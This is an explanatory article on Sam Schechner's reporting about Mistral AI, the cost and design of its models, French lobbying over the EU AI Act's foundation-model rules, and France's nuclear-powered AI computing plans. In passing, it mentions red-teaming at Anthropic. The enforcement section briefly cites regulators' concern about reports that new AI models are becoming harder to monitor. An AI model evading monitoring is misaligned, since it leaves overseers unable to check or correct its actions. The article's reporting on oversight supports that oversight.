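# Sam Schechner's Reporting on Mistral AI and France's Push for National AI Champions

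## Mistral as a low-cost challenger: the February 2024 profile

Sam Schechner is a technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal who writes mostly about artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. In December 2024 he described the team at Anthropic, an American AI developer, that tries to push the company's own models into doing catastrophic things before anyone else can. On his Bluesky profile Schechner also claims a "small role" in "Musk Above the Law", the series about Elon Musk that won the Journal a Pulitzer Prize. Alongside this he has followed Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large AI models, and the French state's attempts to have an AI industry of its own. His main articles on that subject are:

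- 26 February 2024: the Wall Street Journal's *The 9-Month-Old AI Startup Challenging Silicon Valley’s Giants*, a profile of Mistral and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch.
- 10 February 2025: "France Taps Nuclear Power for New AI Training Cluster", an exclusive on a plan to dedicate a gigawatt of nuclear power to AI computing.
- June 2025 to May 2026: several articles on the demand for AI that does not come from the United States. On 9 September 2025, for example, Schechner (2025), in *Mistral AI Doubles Valuation to $14 Billion With ASML Investment*, reported that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, was putting €1.3 billion into Mistral.

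Mistral makes foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can each support many different products, such as chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights of its GPT-4 model private and sells access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and adapt them. Journalists often call such models open source, which slightly overstates how open they are. Fortune (2025) noted that Mistral's open releases do not include the training data, so outsiders can use and alter a model but cannot rebuild it.

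A national champion is a company that a government favours and promotes as its country's contender in a strategic industry. Mistral took on that role within months of its launch. In December 2023 President Emmanuel Macron said of its work, "that's French genius", according to the investment researchers at Contrary Research, and The New York Times called it Europe's "champion" in the headline *Europe’s A.I. ‘Champion’ Sets Sights on Tech Giants in U.S*. Sovereign AI means AI models and computing that a country or customer can run without a foreign company or government being able to cut them off. Fortune found that Europeans already wanted this when Mistral launched in 2023 and wanted it more by 2025, with the Trump administration hostile to European technology rules. Open weights help because nobody abroad can switch off a model that already sits on a customer's own machines.

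### The founding and the money of 2023

A year before the profile appeared, Mensch was 30 and worked at a Google unit in Paris. He left to found Mistral in April 2023, according to Rojas's AFP report *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes* (2025). His co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta's AI laboratory in the same city. Schechner calls them "two engineering-school friends", which is slightly imprecise. École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates* (2025) places Mensch and Lample in the school's 2011 cohort but gives Lacroix's school as the École Normale Supérieure. By January 2024, according to Contrary Research, Mistral had also hired more than half of the team behind Meta's LLaMA, then the best-known family of open-weight models.

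Mistral raised a seed round of €105 million in June 2023, three months before it released its first model. In December it raised about $415 million more, in a round in which the Californian venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took a leading part. The Economist's *Meet the French start up hoping to take on OpenAI* puts the total raised at €490 million ($531 million) and the company's valuation at more than $2 billion. Mistral had 25 employees at the time, so it was valued at more than $80 million per employee. A valuation of that kind has little to do with sales, and investors were betting on the founders' record and the company's possible future.

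In early 2024, Mistral had French founders, a base in France and French political allies, but much of its money was American. Its backers included the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, the chip designer Nvidia, the software company Salesforce and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

### How a small laboratory could spend less

Mensch told the Journal that Mistral would be "the most capital-efficient company in the world of AI". Schechner wrote that Mensch did not think enormous scale was essential or that the United States would necessarily dominate. This claim is as much technical as commercial, and Mistral's published models allow a partial check of it.

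The bill for a model depends heavily on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training it. A common rule of thumb is

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

where a token is a word, or a piece of one, in the training text. A laboratory short of money can try to get more out of each token, and so make do with fewer tokens or a smaller model. Or it can build the model so that each token passes through only some of the parameters, in which case only those count in the formula.

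The Economist attributed Mistral's efficiency particularly to data curation, which means carefully selecting and cleaning the training text. This is plausible but hard to verify, because Mistral has published neither the text nor a description that would let anyone repeat the work. Outsiders can, however, see how well the models perform for their size.

Mistral 7B, the first of them, came out in September 2023. It has seven billion parameters, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows free commercial use. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) tested it against Meta's Llama 2 on reasoning, general knowledge, mathematics and code, and reported that it beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every test. They judged it equal to a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning and comprehension, but only 1.9 times its size on knowledge, probably because a small model has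 less room to store facts.

Much of Mistral 7B's design is meant to reduce the cost of running the model after training. A standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and the memory needed for these comparisons grows with the length of the text. At each layer, Mistral 7B compares a token only with those in the most recent 4,096. Information from further back still passes from layer to layer, but the memory needed stops growing, and for a text of 32,000 tokens it is an eighth of the usual amount. Jiang and colleagues end their paper by arguing that researchers had related a model's ability only to its training cost, and should also consider the cost of running it.

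Mixtral 8x7B, from December 2023, takes the other route to a smaller bill. In an ordinary model each layer contains a large block of parameters through which every token goes. Mixtral has eight such blocks, or "experts", in each layer. A small router network scores the eight for each token, picks the best two and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give the calculation, which in slightly simplified notation is

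$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{7} \text{Softmax}(\text{Top2}(x \cdot W_g))_i \cdot E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the model's current representation of the token, $W_g$ holds the router's weights and $E_i$ is the $i$-th expert. Top2 keeps the two highest scores and replaces the other six with minus infinity. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The six replaced scores get weights of exactly zero, so the computer can skip those experts.

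Mixtral has 47 billion parameters in total and uses 13 billion of them for any one token. The name suggests 8 × 7 = 56 billion, but the experts share the rest of the model. Working from the published dimensions, one expert comes to about 5.6 billion parameters across all 32 layers. Eight make 45 billion and two make 11 billion, and every token also uses about 1.6 billion shared parameters. (The word "expert" misleads a little, too. When Jiang and colleagues looked at which experts the router chose, they found no clear division by subject: philosophy and biology papers went to much the same ones. The router seemed to respond more to syntax, such as the indentation in computer code.)

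These are some of the results in the Mixtral paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, MATH is a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a programming test.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 62.5% | 12.7% | 26.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 13 billion | 55.6% | 6.0% | 18.9% |
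| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 69.9% | 13.8% | 29.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 70.6% | 28.4% | 40.2% |

Mixtral's lead over Llama 2 70B, the largest Llama 2 model, is big in mathematics and code but close to nothing on MMLU. Llama 2 70B scored higher on three tests, by as much as three points, so the abstract's claim that Mixtral matches or beats it on all of them is too strong. Mistral's staff ran these comparisons, and the results in the two papers differ slightly. Mistral 7B scores 60.1% on MMLU in the first paper and 62.5% in the second, a difference more than three times the size of Mixtral's lead over Llama 2 70B on the same exam. In the second paper, the smaller Llama 2 also overtakes Mistral 7B on one test of general knowledge. Small margins in either paper therefore deserve little weight. The large ones are more convincing, and they support the view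 that Mistral was getting unusual ability out of each unit of computing.

On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, Mixtral had a rating of 1121 in late December 2023. That was just above the 1117 of OpenAI's low-priced GPT-3.5 Turbo, but well below the 1243 of its flagship, GPT-4 Turbo. A gap of that size means that voters would prefer GPT-4 Turbo to Mixtral about two times in three.

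Mixtral computes with only 13 billion parameters for each token, but it must keep all 47 billion in memory because the router may choose any expert for the next token. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that routing brings some overhead, so the design suits a service that handles many requests at once better than a single user with one machine.

### What the $22 million figure covers

The best-known figures from the profile are the training costs, roughly $22 million for Mistral's new model against $50 million to $100 million or more for OpenAI's. Axios' *How Mistral became French for AI* (2024), which retold the Journal's interview three days later in rounder figures, makes clear that the first number came from Mensch. It is for Mistral Large, which the company launched on the day of the profile, not for Mistral 7B or Mixtral. For the comparison, Axios refers only to "OpenAI's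 models". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so the upper end of the range is the appropriate figure for GPT-4. Both figures therefore come from the heads of the companies concerned, who gave no accounts to support them.

A figure for training cost usually means the computing for the run that produced the finished model, which can be a small part of a laboratory's spending. Mistral 7B took about 200,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), according to Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, and the compute alone would have cost an estimated $400,000 to $450,000. That is less than half of one per cent of the seed round that Mistral had just closed. A laboratory also pays for experiments, failed runs, buying and cleaning data, and salaries, and Mistral was hiring people whom Google and Meta also wanted.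 After release, answering users' questions costs money too, and a popular model can use more computing this way than it did in training. Axios' account gives no breakdown of Mensch's figure, so it is unclear whether it includes any of these other costs.

Such figures can also leave out help in kind. In the acknowledgements to the Mistral 7B paper, Jiang and colleagues thank the operators of Leonardo, a publicly funded supercomputer in Italy, for "their resources and help". They do not say how much computing time that meant or who paid for it.

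Timing matters at least as much, because whoever trains a model later has better chips and other people's published methods to copy. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, eleven months before Mistral Large. Mistral Large scored lower than GPT-4 on MMLU, though its 81.2% put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's Gemini Pro. The comparison therefore supports the fairly modest claim that in early 2024 a small laboratory could come close to the previous year's best model for a quarter of the price or less. That was still news, because many people in the industry thought only the largest companies could afford to take part.

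The low training bill for Mistral Large is much weaker evidence that a company can stay near the front on so little money, and Mistral has not behaved as if it could. Mensch told French lawmakers in May 2026 that the company was spending €1 billion on research and development that year, according to longform.social, which is about fifty times that bill. A Forbes article of April 2026, reposted on QOSHE as *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026), reports that the company is not yet profitable because of its spending on computing and data. Mistral may well still get more from each euro than its American rivals do, but it needs far more money than the profile suggested.

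### Microsoft, and a model without open weights

Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral on the day the profile came out, and the Journal put the news in its subheading. Microsoft would offer Mistral Large to customers of Azure, its cloud computing service, and Mistral could use Azure for its own work. Microsoft also invested €15 million (about $16 million), less than one per cent of Mistral's $2 billion valuation. Axios compared the investment with the $13 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI, around 800 times as much.

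The small sum makes it hard to argue that Microsoft had bought control. The arrangement was also not exclusive, as Amazon was adding Mistral's models to its own cloud service and IBM announced that it would offer a version of Mixtral. Mistral, which had a few dozen employees and almost no sales force, mainly gained access to Azure's customers around the world. Axios suggested that for Microsoft, a French partner was a way to show good faith to regulators and to offset its bet on OpenAI's closed models. European Union officials said they would examine whether the agreement harmed competition, and it set off a dispute in Brussels over Mistral's recent lobbying on AI rules.

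Still, the partnership fits poorly with the profile's story. Schechner presented Mistral as a challenge to the conventional wisdom that the winners in AI would be American giants, but the same day the company began selling its best model through one of them.

Many developers were more bothered that Mistral Large had no open weights. Mistral also did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the mixture-of-experts design contributed to the low training cost. Customers could use the model through Mistral's platform, through Azure or under a custom arrangement, but they could not simply download it. Critics saw the Microsoft deal and the closed models as a break with the openness on which Mistral had built its reputation.

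The criticism is fair as far as Mistral Large goes, since the company had won its following by giving away its best models and was now withholding its best one. But it is doubtful that Microsoft caused the change, because Mistral had already released a closed model, Mistral Medium, in late 2023, before any partnership was announced. A simpler explanation is that the earlier models' licence, Apache 2.0, allows any cloud company to download Mixtral and sell access to it without paying Mistral. A firm that had taken €490 million from investors needed a product that others could not get for free. Axios described Mistral's release of both open and closed models as a new position in the debate between the two approaches.

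Mensch was still answering the charge a year later. In a March 2025 interview with Fortune, he recommitted Mistral to open source and denied rumours that it was going public. The company's later conduct is better evidence than his statements. In *Mistral*, a profile for Time, Ostrovsky (2026) wrote that the company had made openness a business strategy while many leading AI developers were retreating from it. *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) reported that the October 2026 flagship, a distant successor to the model that had prompted the charge, also had weights open for download.

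## French lobbying and the AI Act's rules for foundation models

Mistral released its first models in late 2023, as the European Union was deciding what obligations the makers of such models would have to the public. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, had started in 2021 as a set of rules for particular uses of AI. By then the hardest question was whether it should also cover foundation models themselves. France campaigned against this, and a former French minister who had co-founded Mistral helped organise the campaign.

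Schechner's own reporting covers only a small, early part of this subject. His April 2023 Journal article, "Europe to ChatGPT: Disclose Your Sources," dealt with a draft of the Act. The article is paywalled, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could be forced to show its sources* repeated its main finding that developers would have to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material behind their models. The parts of the February 2024 profile that Axios repeated concern training costs, not lobbying.

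Nearly everything else comes from sources other than Schechner. The Economist and The New York Times reported on the former minister's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, made the case that Mistral and others had captured the negotiation. The best sources for the December 2023 deal are the EU's press release and news agency reports.

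### From Parliament's draft to the December deal

The European Commission's original proposal banned a few uses of AI, imposed heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment, and left most of the rest alone. Because these rules depended on how AI was used, they were a poor fit for a model that could do almost anything. ChatGPT's popularity then took EU legislators by surprise (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

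In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of all foundation models, including small models and those given away for free. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to check their training data for bias, test and document the model, and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training as well.

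Executives from about 150 European companies answered the same month with an open letter warning that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Corporate Europe Observatory names three initiators: Cédric O, the former minister at Mistral; René Obermann, chairman of Airbus; and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whom The Economist later quoted as a representative of General Catalyst, one of Mistral's backers.

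Parliament then had to agree a text with the Council, where the 27 national governments sit. In October Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed a compromise with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. It seemed to have broad support until November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Fortune (2023) called the move unexpected and reported that the talks fell into disarray. The three governments wanted companies such as OpenAI to regulate themselves, with stricter law only for those offering high-risk applications.

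Their joint paper called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would publish model cards, short documents on what a model is for, where it fails and how its makers tested it. A public body could check the cards, but developers would face no fines at first. The governments might add sanctions later if companies kept breaking the codes. They reasoned that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology.

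Time reported in 2024 that Mensch also wanted lawmakers to regulate how others use general-purpose models rather than the models themselves. O made the same argument to French deputies in 2026, saying that no law regulates hammers, but nobody may hit a person with one. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy questioning him, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

A more practical objection to regulating only the uses of AI is that the customers responsible for complying may lack the information they need to do so. If a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a Mistral model, the firm carries the high-risk duties, but only Mistral knows what went into the training data and how the model behaved in tests. The opposing worry is also reasonable, since rules for models create paperwork even when nobody uses the models for anything dangerous, and this burdens young companies most.

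The negotiators reached a deal on Friday 8 December, after what the Council's press release called three days of "marathon" talks (reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement*, 2023). They had also been arguing over police use of face recognition, according to an AP report carried by Michigan Public (2023), so foundation models were one of several issues being bargained over. Bertuzzi, in *Landmark AI Deal*, saw the result as a decisive test of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread to other countries.

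Three days after the deal on the AI Act, Macron complained in a speech in Toulouse that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France held out until 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors of all 27 EU countries approved the text. Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, according to *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved* (Meyer, 2024).

### The duties in Articles 51 to 55

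The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for what most people had been calling a foundation model. Under Article 53, every developer of one must:

- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

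Article 54 adds that a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

The Act partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes the weights and basic technical information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties and need not appoint a representative, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Mistral 7B, with its Apache licence, is the kind of model that benefits, unlike the closed Mistral Large of February 2024.

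The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models. Article 51 presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue under Article 52 that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use it. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. These duties also apply to models with open weights.

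The rule of thumb for training compute gives a feel for where the line falls. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text:

$$6 \times (100 \times 10^{9}) \times (17 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.02 \times 10^{25}$$

A model with about 100 billion parameters would cross the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, used nearly four times the threshold. Mixtral uses only 13 billion parameters for each token and would need around 128 trillion tokens to reach it. Using fewer parameters per token saves money and also lets a developer train on more data before the Act's extra duties apply.

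Mistral Large may have been close to the AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. A leading AI chip of 2024 could do perhaps $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, so reaching the threshold would take about seven million chip-hours. At $2 to $4 an hour, that would cost $14 million to $28 million, and Mensch's figure of roughly $22 million for the model is near the middle of that range. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that Corporate Europe Observatory was too confident when it stated in early 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the threshold.

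Compared with the two opposing proposals, the final text falls somewhere in between.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for every model | Yes, a long list | No | Yes, a short list |
| Extra tier for the most powerful models | No | No | Yes, presumed above $10^{25}$ FLOPs |
| Role of industry codes | Minor | The main instrument | One way to show compliance with the law |
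| Fines | Yes | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act regulates foundation models and allows fines, both of which France had opposed, but France did much better on the content of the rules. Most developers, including Mistral for its smaller models, must meet documentation and disclosure requirements rather than a general obligation to find and reduce risks.

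### Cédric O's two roles

Cédric O (O is his full surname) advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019. He was then secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. Eleven months later he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo. He advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of his hearing on 13 May 2026 before a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence.

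The New York Times described O as the leader of the lobbying effort, in an article that DT Next also ran as *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ eyes tech giants in US*. During the same months, O and Mensch both sat on a generative AI committee that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had set up, alongside Meta, Google, Renault and others. O was advising the government on AI while he advised, and partly owned, a company that stood to gain or lose a lot from the government's position. That is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, whether or not the law allowed it, and French senators criticised it.

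The public case that O broke legal rules is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory says that the HATVP, France's ethics authority for public officials, had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies. If so, his role at Mistral is hard to reconcile with the ban. But the group does not quote the decision, and its summary is not enough to show that O broke the ban. That depends largely on which companies and officials the ban covered, and for how long.

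The group also writes that O's shares "reportedly earned him 23 million euros". This is more likely the shares' value on paper than cash he received. At Mistral's December 2023 valuation of about $2 billion, €23 million would be a stake of a little over one per cent.

Critics also accuse O of changing his views on regulation when he changed jobs. As a minister in 2022, he told a conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation", and accepted that Europe might end up with different rules from America. A year later he was organising the open letter against the Act. When Chatelain asked him about the apparent change in 2026, O replied that his positions had not changed by an iota and offered to send her quotations to prove it.

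His explanation is that the law changed. He thought the original version, which regulated uses, was well balanced, and he objects to regulating a technology because of its power. This is at least consistent with what he said in 2022, when the Commission's proposal contained no rules for models like ChatGPT. He also told the deputies that some high-risk rules should be tougher, including those for products aimed at children, the business he is now in. This suggests he was not simply following his financial interests.

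Other parts of the testimony are less reliable. O said that the provisions he objected to arrived in September 2023, but Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models in June, and his own open letter followed within weeks. He may have been thinking of the compute threshold, which came later. He also said that developers above the threshold must seek authorisation, but they only have to notify the Commission. He complained that the rule makes no distinction between computing power used by the weather service and by a maker of cat videos. However, a model built only to study clouds is not a general-purpose model, so the threshold would not apply to it.

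O's strongest point is that lawyers and compliance staff are a real burden for small companies. But a firm that spends $14 million or more on one training run is not very small. If powerful models become easier to train, as O expects, the threshold could cover smaller firms, though the Commission can change it.

### How much the lobbying changed

There is good evidence that Mistral influenced the French position. Within about two months of its founding, its representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, and attended a dinner hosted by Macron. The Economist wrote that O, with Macron's backing, co-ordinated a Franco-German effort against provisions that could have forced Mistral to reveal its data recipe. Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes a tweet by Stanislas Polu, founder of the Paris AI company Dust and a guest at the same dinner, who marvelled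 that he could say something one week and see the state announce a policy based on it the next. The tweet shows remarkable access, but the quoted text does not mention the AI Act.

It is less clear whether the effort succeeded, and press accounts disagree. The Economist called it successful and wrote that negotiators had cut the provisions on data from the bill. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* describes France as trying "unsuccessfully" to water down the Act. The Economist overstated the change to the data provisions. Article 53 still requires the "sufficiently detailed summary" that the Journal had found in the April 2023 draft, and the summary must now cover all training content, not just copyrighted works. Mistral did avoid having to publish how it selects and filters text.

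Corporate Europe Observatory points to the companies' satisfaction. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis, head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, credited "significant improvements on the finish line". Both companies could accept the outcome, and Andrulis came close to claiming credit for it. But lobbyists like to tell investors and clients that they won, so these remarks may overstate the companies' influence.

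The order of events is another reason not to give the November paper too much weight. Spain's October plan already had two tiers of obligations, and the final Act looks much like it, so the French blockade won fairly little compared with that plan. The bigger retreat, from Parliament's long list of obligations to a short one, had begun earlier, but so had company lobbying.

Germany and Italy sided with France. Germany had its own champion in Aleph Alpha, which had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating applications rather than models, and the German government took up the argument. Italy had no comparable company but still signed the paper. Both governments also had to consider manufacturers that wanted to use AI without extra costs. Mistral's lobbying probably explains much of France's energy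 in the dispute, but all three governments also had industrial reasons of their own.

Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, announced on 26 February 2024, increased suspicion about the lobbying. Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been preparing the deal during the negotiation. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, many participants had noticed that Microsoft and Google lobbied less towards the end, with Mistral doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had served as a front. The French government denied the charge.

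The suspicion was reasonable. Only 24 days passed between the ambassadors' vote and the announcement, and companies seldom arrange such a partnership so quickly, so the talks probably overlapped with at least the end of France's resistance. But that does not show that Microsoft was directing Mistral. Both companies stood to gain from weak rules, and Microsoft could leave a popular French start-up to argue for them. The threshold in the final Act also burdens OpenAI, Microsoft's main partner, far more than Mistral, which would be a poor result for Microsoft if Mistral had been lobbying on its behalf. Britain's competition authority concluded in May 2024 that the partnership did not give Microsoft material influence over Mistral.

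### The Code of Practice and the start of enforcement

Mistral softened its tone after the Act became law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex that in March 2025 Mensch called the Act premature and too focused on technology but "in a workable state", and named market fragmentation as one of Europe's bigger problems. But on 3 July 2025 Mistral still joined Airbus, ASML and about forty other companies in asking for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses.

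A week later the Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts had drafted it, and developers may sign it to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. Mistral was among the first to say it would sign, while Meta refused. Mistral had asked for a delay, but the duties were due to apply on 2 August 2025 regardless, and the code offered a fairly cheap and predictable way to comply. Signing also suited a company that markets itself as a trustworthy European supplier.

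The EU eventually granted the part of the delay that mattered less to Mistral as a model developer. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models had already started on time. O told the deputies that he regretted the postponement of the high-risk rules, although his old company had asked for a delay.

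Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

By late November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop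 ways to check figures such as training compute. Mistral has the same incentive as its American rivals to keep training compute under $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, and publishing a flagship model's weights will not exempt it from the extra duties if the model exceeds that threshold.

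## Nuclear power for AI: the February 2025 report on France's planned computing site

Before Macron resisted EU rules on AI, his government was already funding the technology through a national strategy launched in 2018, the year after he took office. The first phase put €1.5 billion into research, including four institutes and a supercomputer called Jean Zay. From 2022, a second phase added €1 billion for training and innovation. Business France's *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025) also announced a third phase, in which the state would support new infrastructure and spread AI through businesses and public services. It was a government brochure for the AI summit that Macron hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

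As the summit opened, the Journal published Schechner's exclusive, "France Taps Nuclear Power for New AI Training Cluster", about a planned site that would grow to 500,000 chips. By comparison, Jean Zay, France's most powerful supercomputer, had a little over 1,400 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. In a post that morning, Schechner wrote that France was "pushing to build huge AI training facilities powered by its nuclear plants". The article is paywalled, but MNI's *France Pledges 1GW Nuclear Power to AI Project* summarised its figures and insideHPC's *‘Plug, Baby, Plug’* quoted parts of it.

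### Why electricity limits AI training

Training a large model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks or months, with constant power and cooling. A company with enough money can often get chips sooner than a new power station or high-voltage line. Josh Parker, a sustainability director at Nvidia, called power "the number one consideration for getting access to AI", a remark that TechRadar's *France set to pledge one gigawatt of nuclear power for AI* took from the Journal. The Journal also reported that training the leading models of the time used about 30 megawatts, and that this could reach 5 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than 160 times as much.

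France has 57 reactors at 18 plants, which supply about two-thirds of its electricity, according to the Journal's figures in Nover (2025), in *France’s nuclear power supply to fuel AI*. It also had power to spare. Business France puts the country's net exports in 2024 at 89 terawatt-hours, the largest surplus in the EU. Spread over the year, that is

$$\frac{89{,}000\ \text{GWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}} \approx 10.2\ \text{GW}$$

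A one-gigawatt site running day and night would therefore use about a tenth of the electricity France was exporting. Macron contrasted this with Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill", saying that in France it was "plug, baby, plug".

The average somewhat overstates France's surplus, which shrinks on cold winter evenings because many French homes have electric heating. The word "dedicated" could also mislead, since S&P Global describes the offer as 1 to 2 gigawatts of existing nuclear capacity, and the site was to draw its power through the national high-voltage grid. The pledge is best understood as a promise of supply and a quick connection, not of a new reactor or one reserved for AI.

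For a developer in a hurry, the availability of power in France mattered more than its price. EDF, the state-owned electricity company, was aiming for about €70 per megawatt-hour before taxes and network fees. At that price, a constant gigawatt costs about €610 million a year, while the AI chips that would use that much power cost tens of billions.

### One gigawatt and 500,000 chips

The company behind the plan was Fluidstack, a London-based firm that rents out computing on AI chips and counted Mistral among its customers. It hoped to start construction in the third quarter of 2025. By MNI's account of the Journal's article, the site would then grow in stages:

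| Date | Power | Nvidia chips | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 250 megawatts | about 120,000 | 2.1 kilowatts |
| 2028 | 1 gigawatt | 500,000 | 2.0 kilowatts |
| 2030, possibly | 10 gigawatts | no figure | – |

The first two rows are consistent, and 2 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable figure. The newest Nvidia chips of early 2025 drew about 1 kilowatt each, and the rest would go to other server parts, the network and cooling. At the same rate, 10 gigawatts would power about five million chips. That would also use nearly all of France's 2024 electricity export surplus, so the figure in the last row was more an ambition than a plan.

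The funding figures are harder to reconcile. Fluidstack intended to raise €10 billion in loans, along with newer kinds of financing that use the chips themselves as security. In its press release, Fluidstack gave an initial €10 billion for a first phase that would "ultimately host close to 500,000" chips. That comes to €20,000 per chip, which would not have paid for the chips, let alone the buildings. Divided among the first 120,000 chips, the same €10 billion is about €83,000 each. *CoreWeave of Europe*, by the investment researchers at Sacra, puts the whole 500,000-chip site at €42 billion, or about €84,000 per chip. The €10 billion was probably enough for the first quarter of the project, and the Journal's smaller first stage makes more sense than the company's version.

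Fluidstack still had to secure financing and chips, though Nvidia had assured it that chips would be available. Its agreement with the French government was a memorandum of understanding, which usually doesn't commit anyone to build anything. Loans against chips are also difficult to get without customers. Chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so lenders want a long contract with someone who will rent them.

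### Who was behind the €109 billion

The site was part of a €109 billion (about $113 billion) investment package that Macron announced at the summit. TechRadar called the package private investment, and the French state was not spending that sum. The state had spent €2.5 billion on AI since 2018, less than a fortieth as much.

Much of the capital was foreign. AFP's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025) reported that the French presidency valued a planned campus backed by the United Arab Emirates at €30 billion to €50 billion. The Canadian asset manager Brookfield pledged €20 billion. With Fluidstack's €10 billion, these commitments make up between 55% and 73% of the total. Calling the Emirati part "private" is imprecise, since the money comes from MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, and Macron negotiated the deal with the country's president.

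France mainly offered land, quicker procedures and grid connections rather than money. It also offered large data centres two conditional discounts per megawatt-hour: €10.50 off electricity tax and €5.70 off network fees. A site that used a full gigawatt all year and qualified for both would save about €140 million annually.

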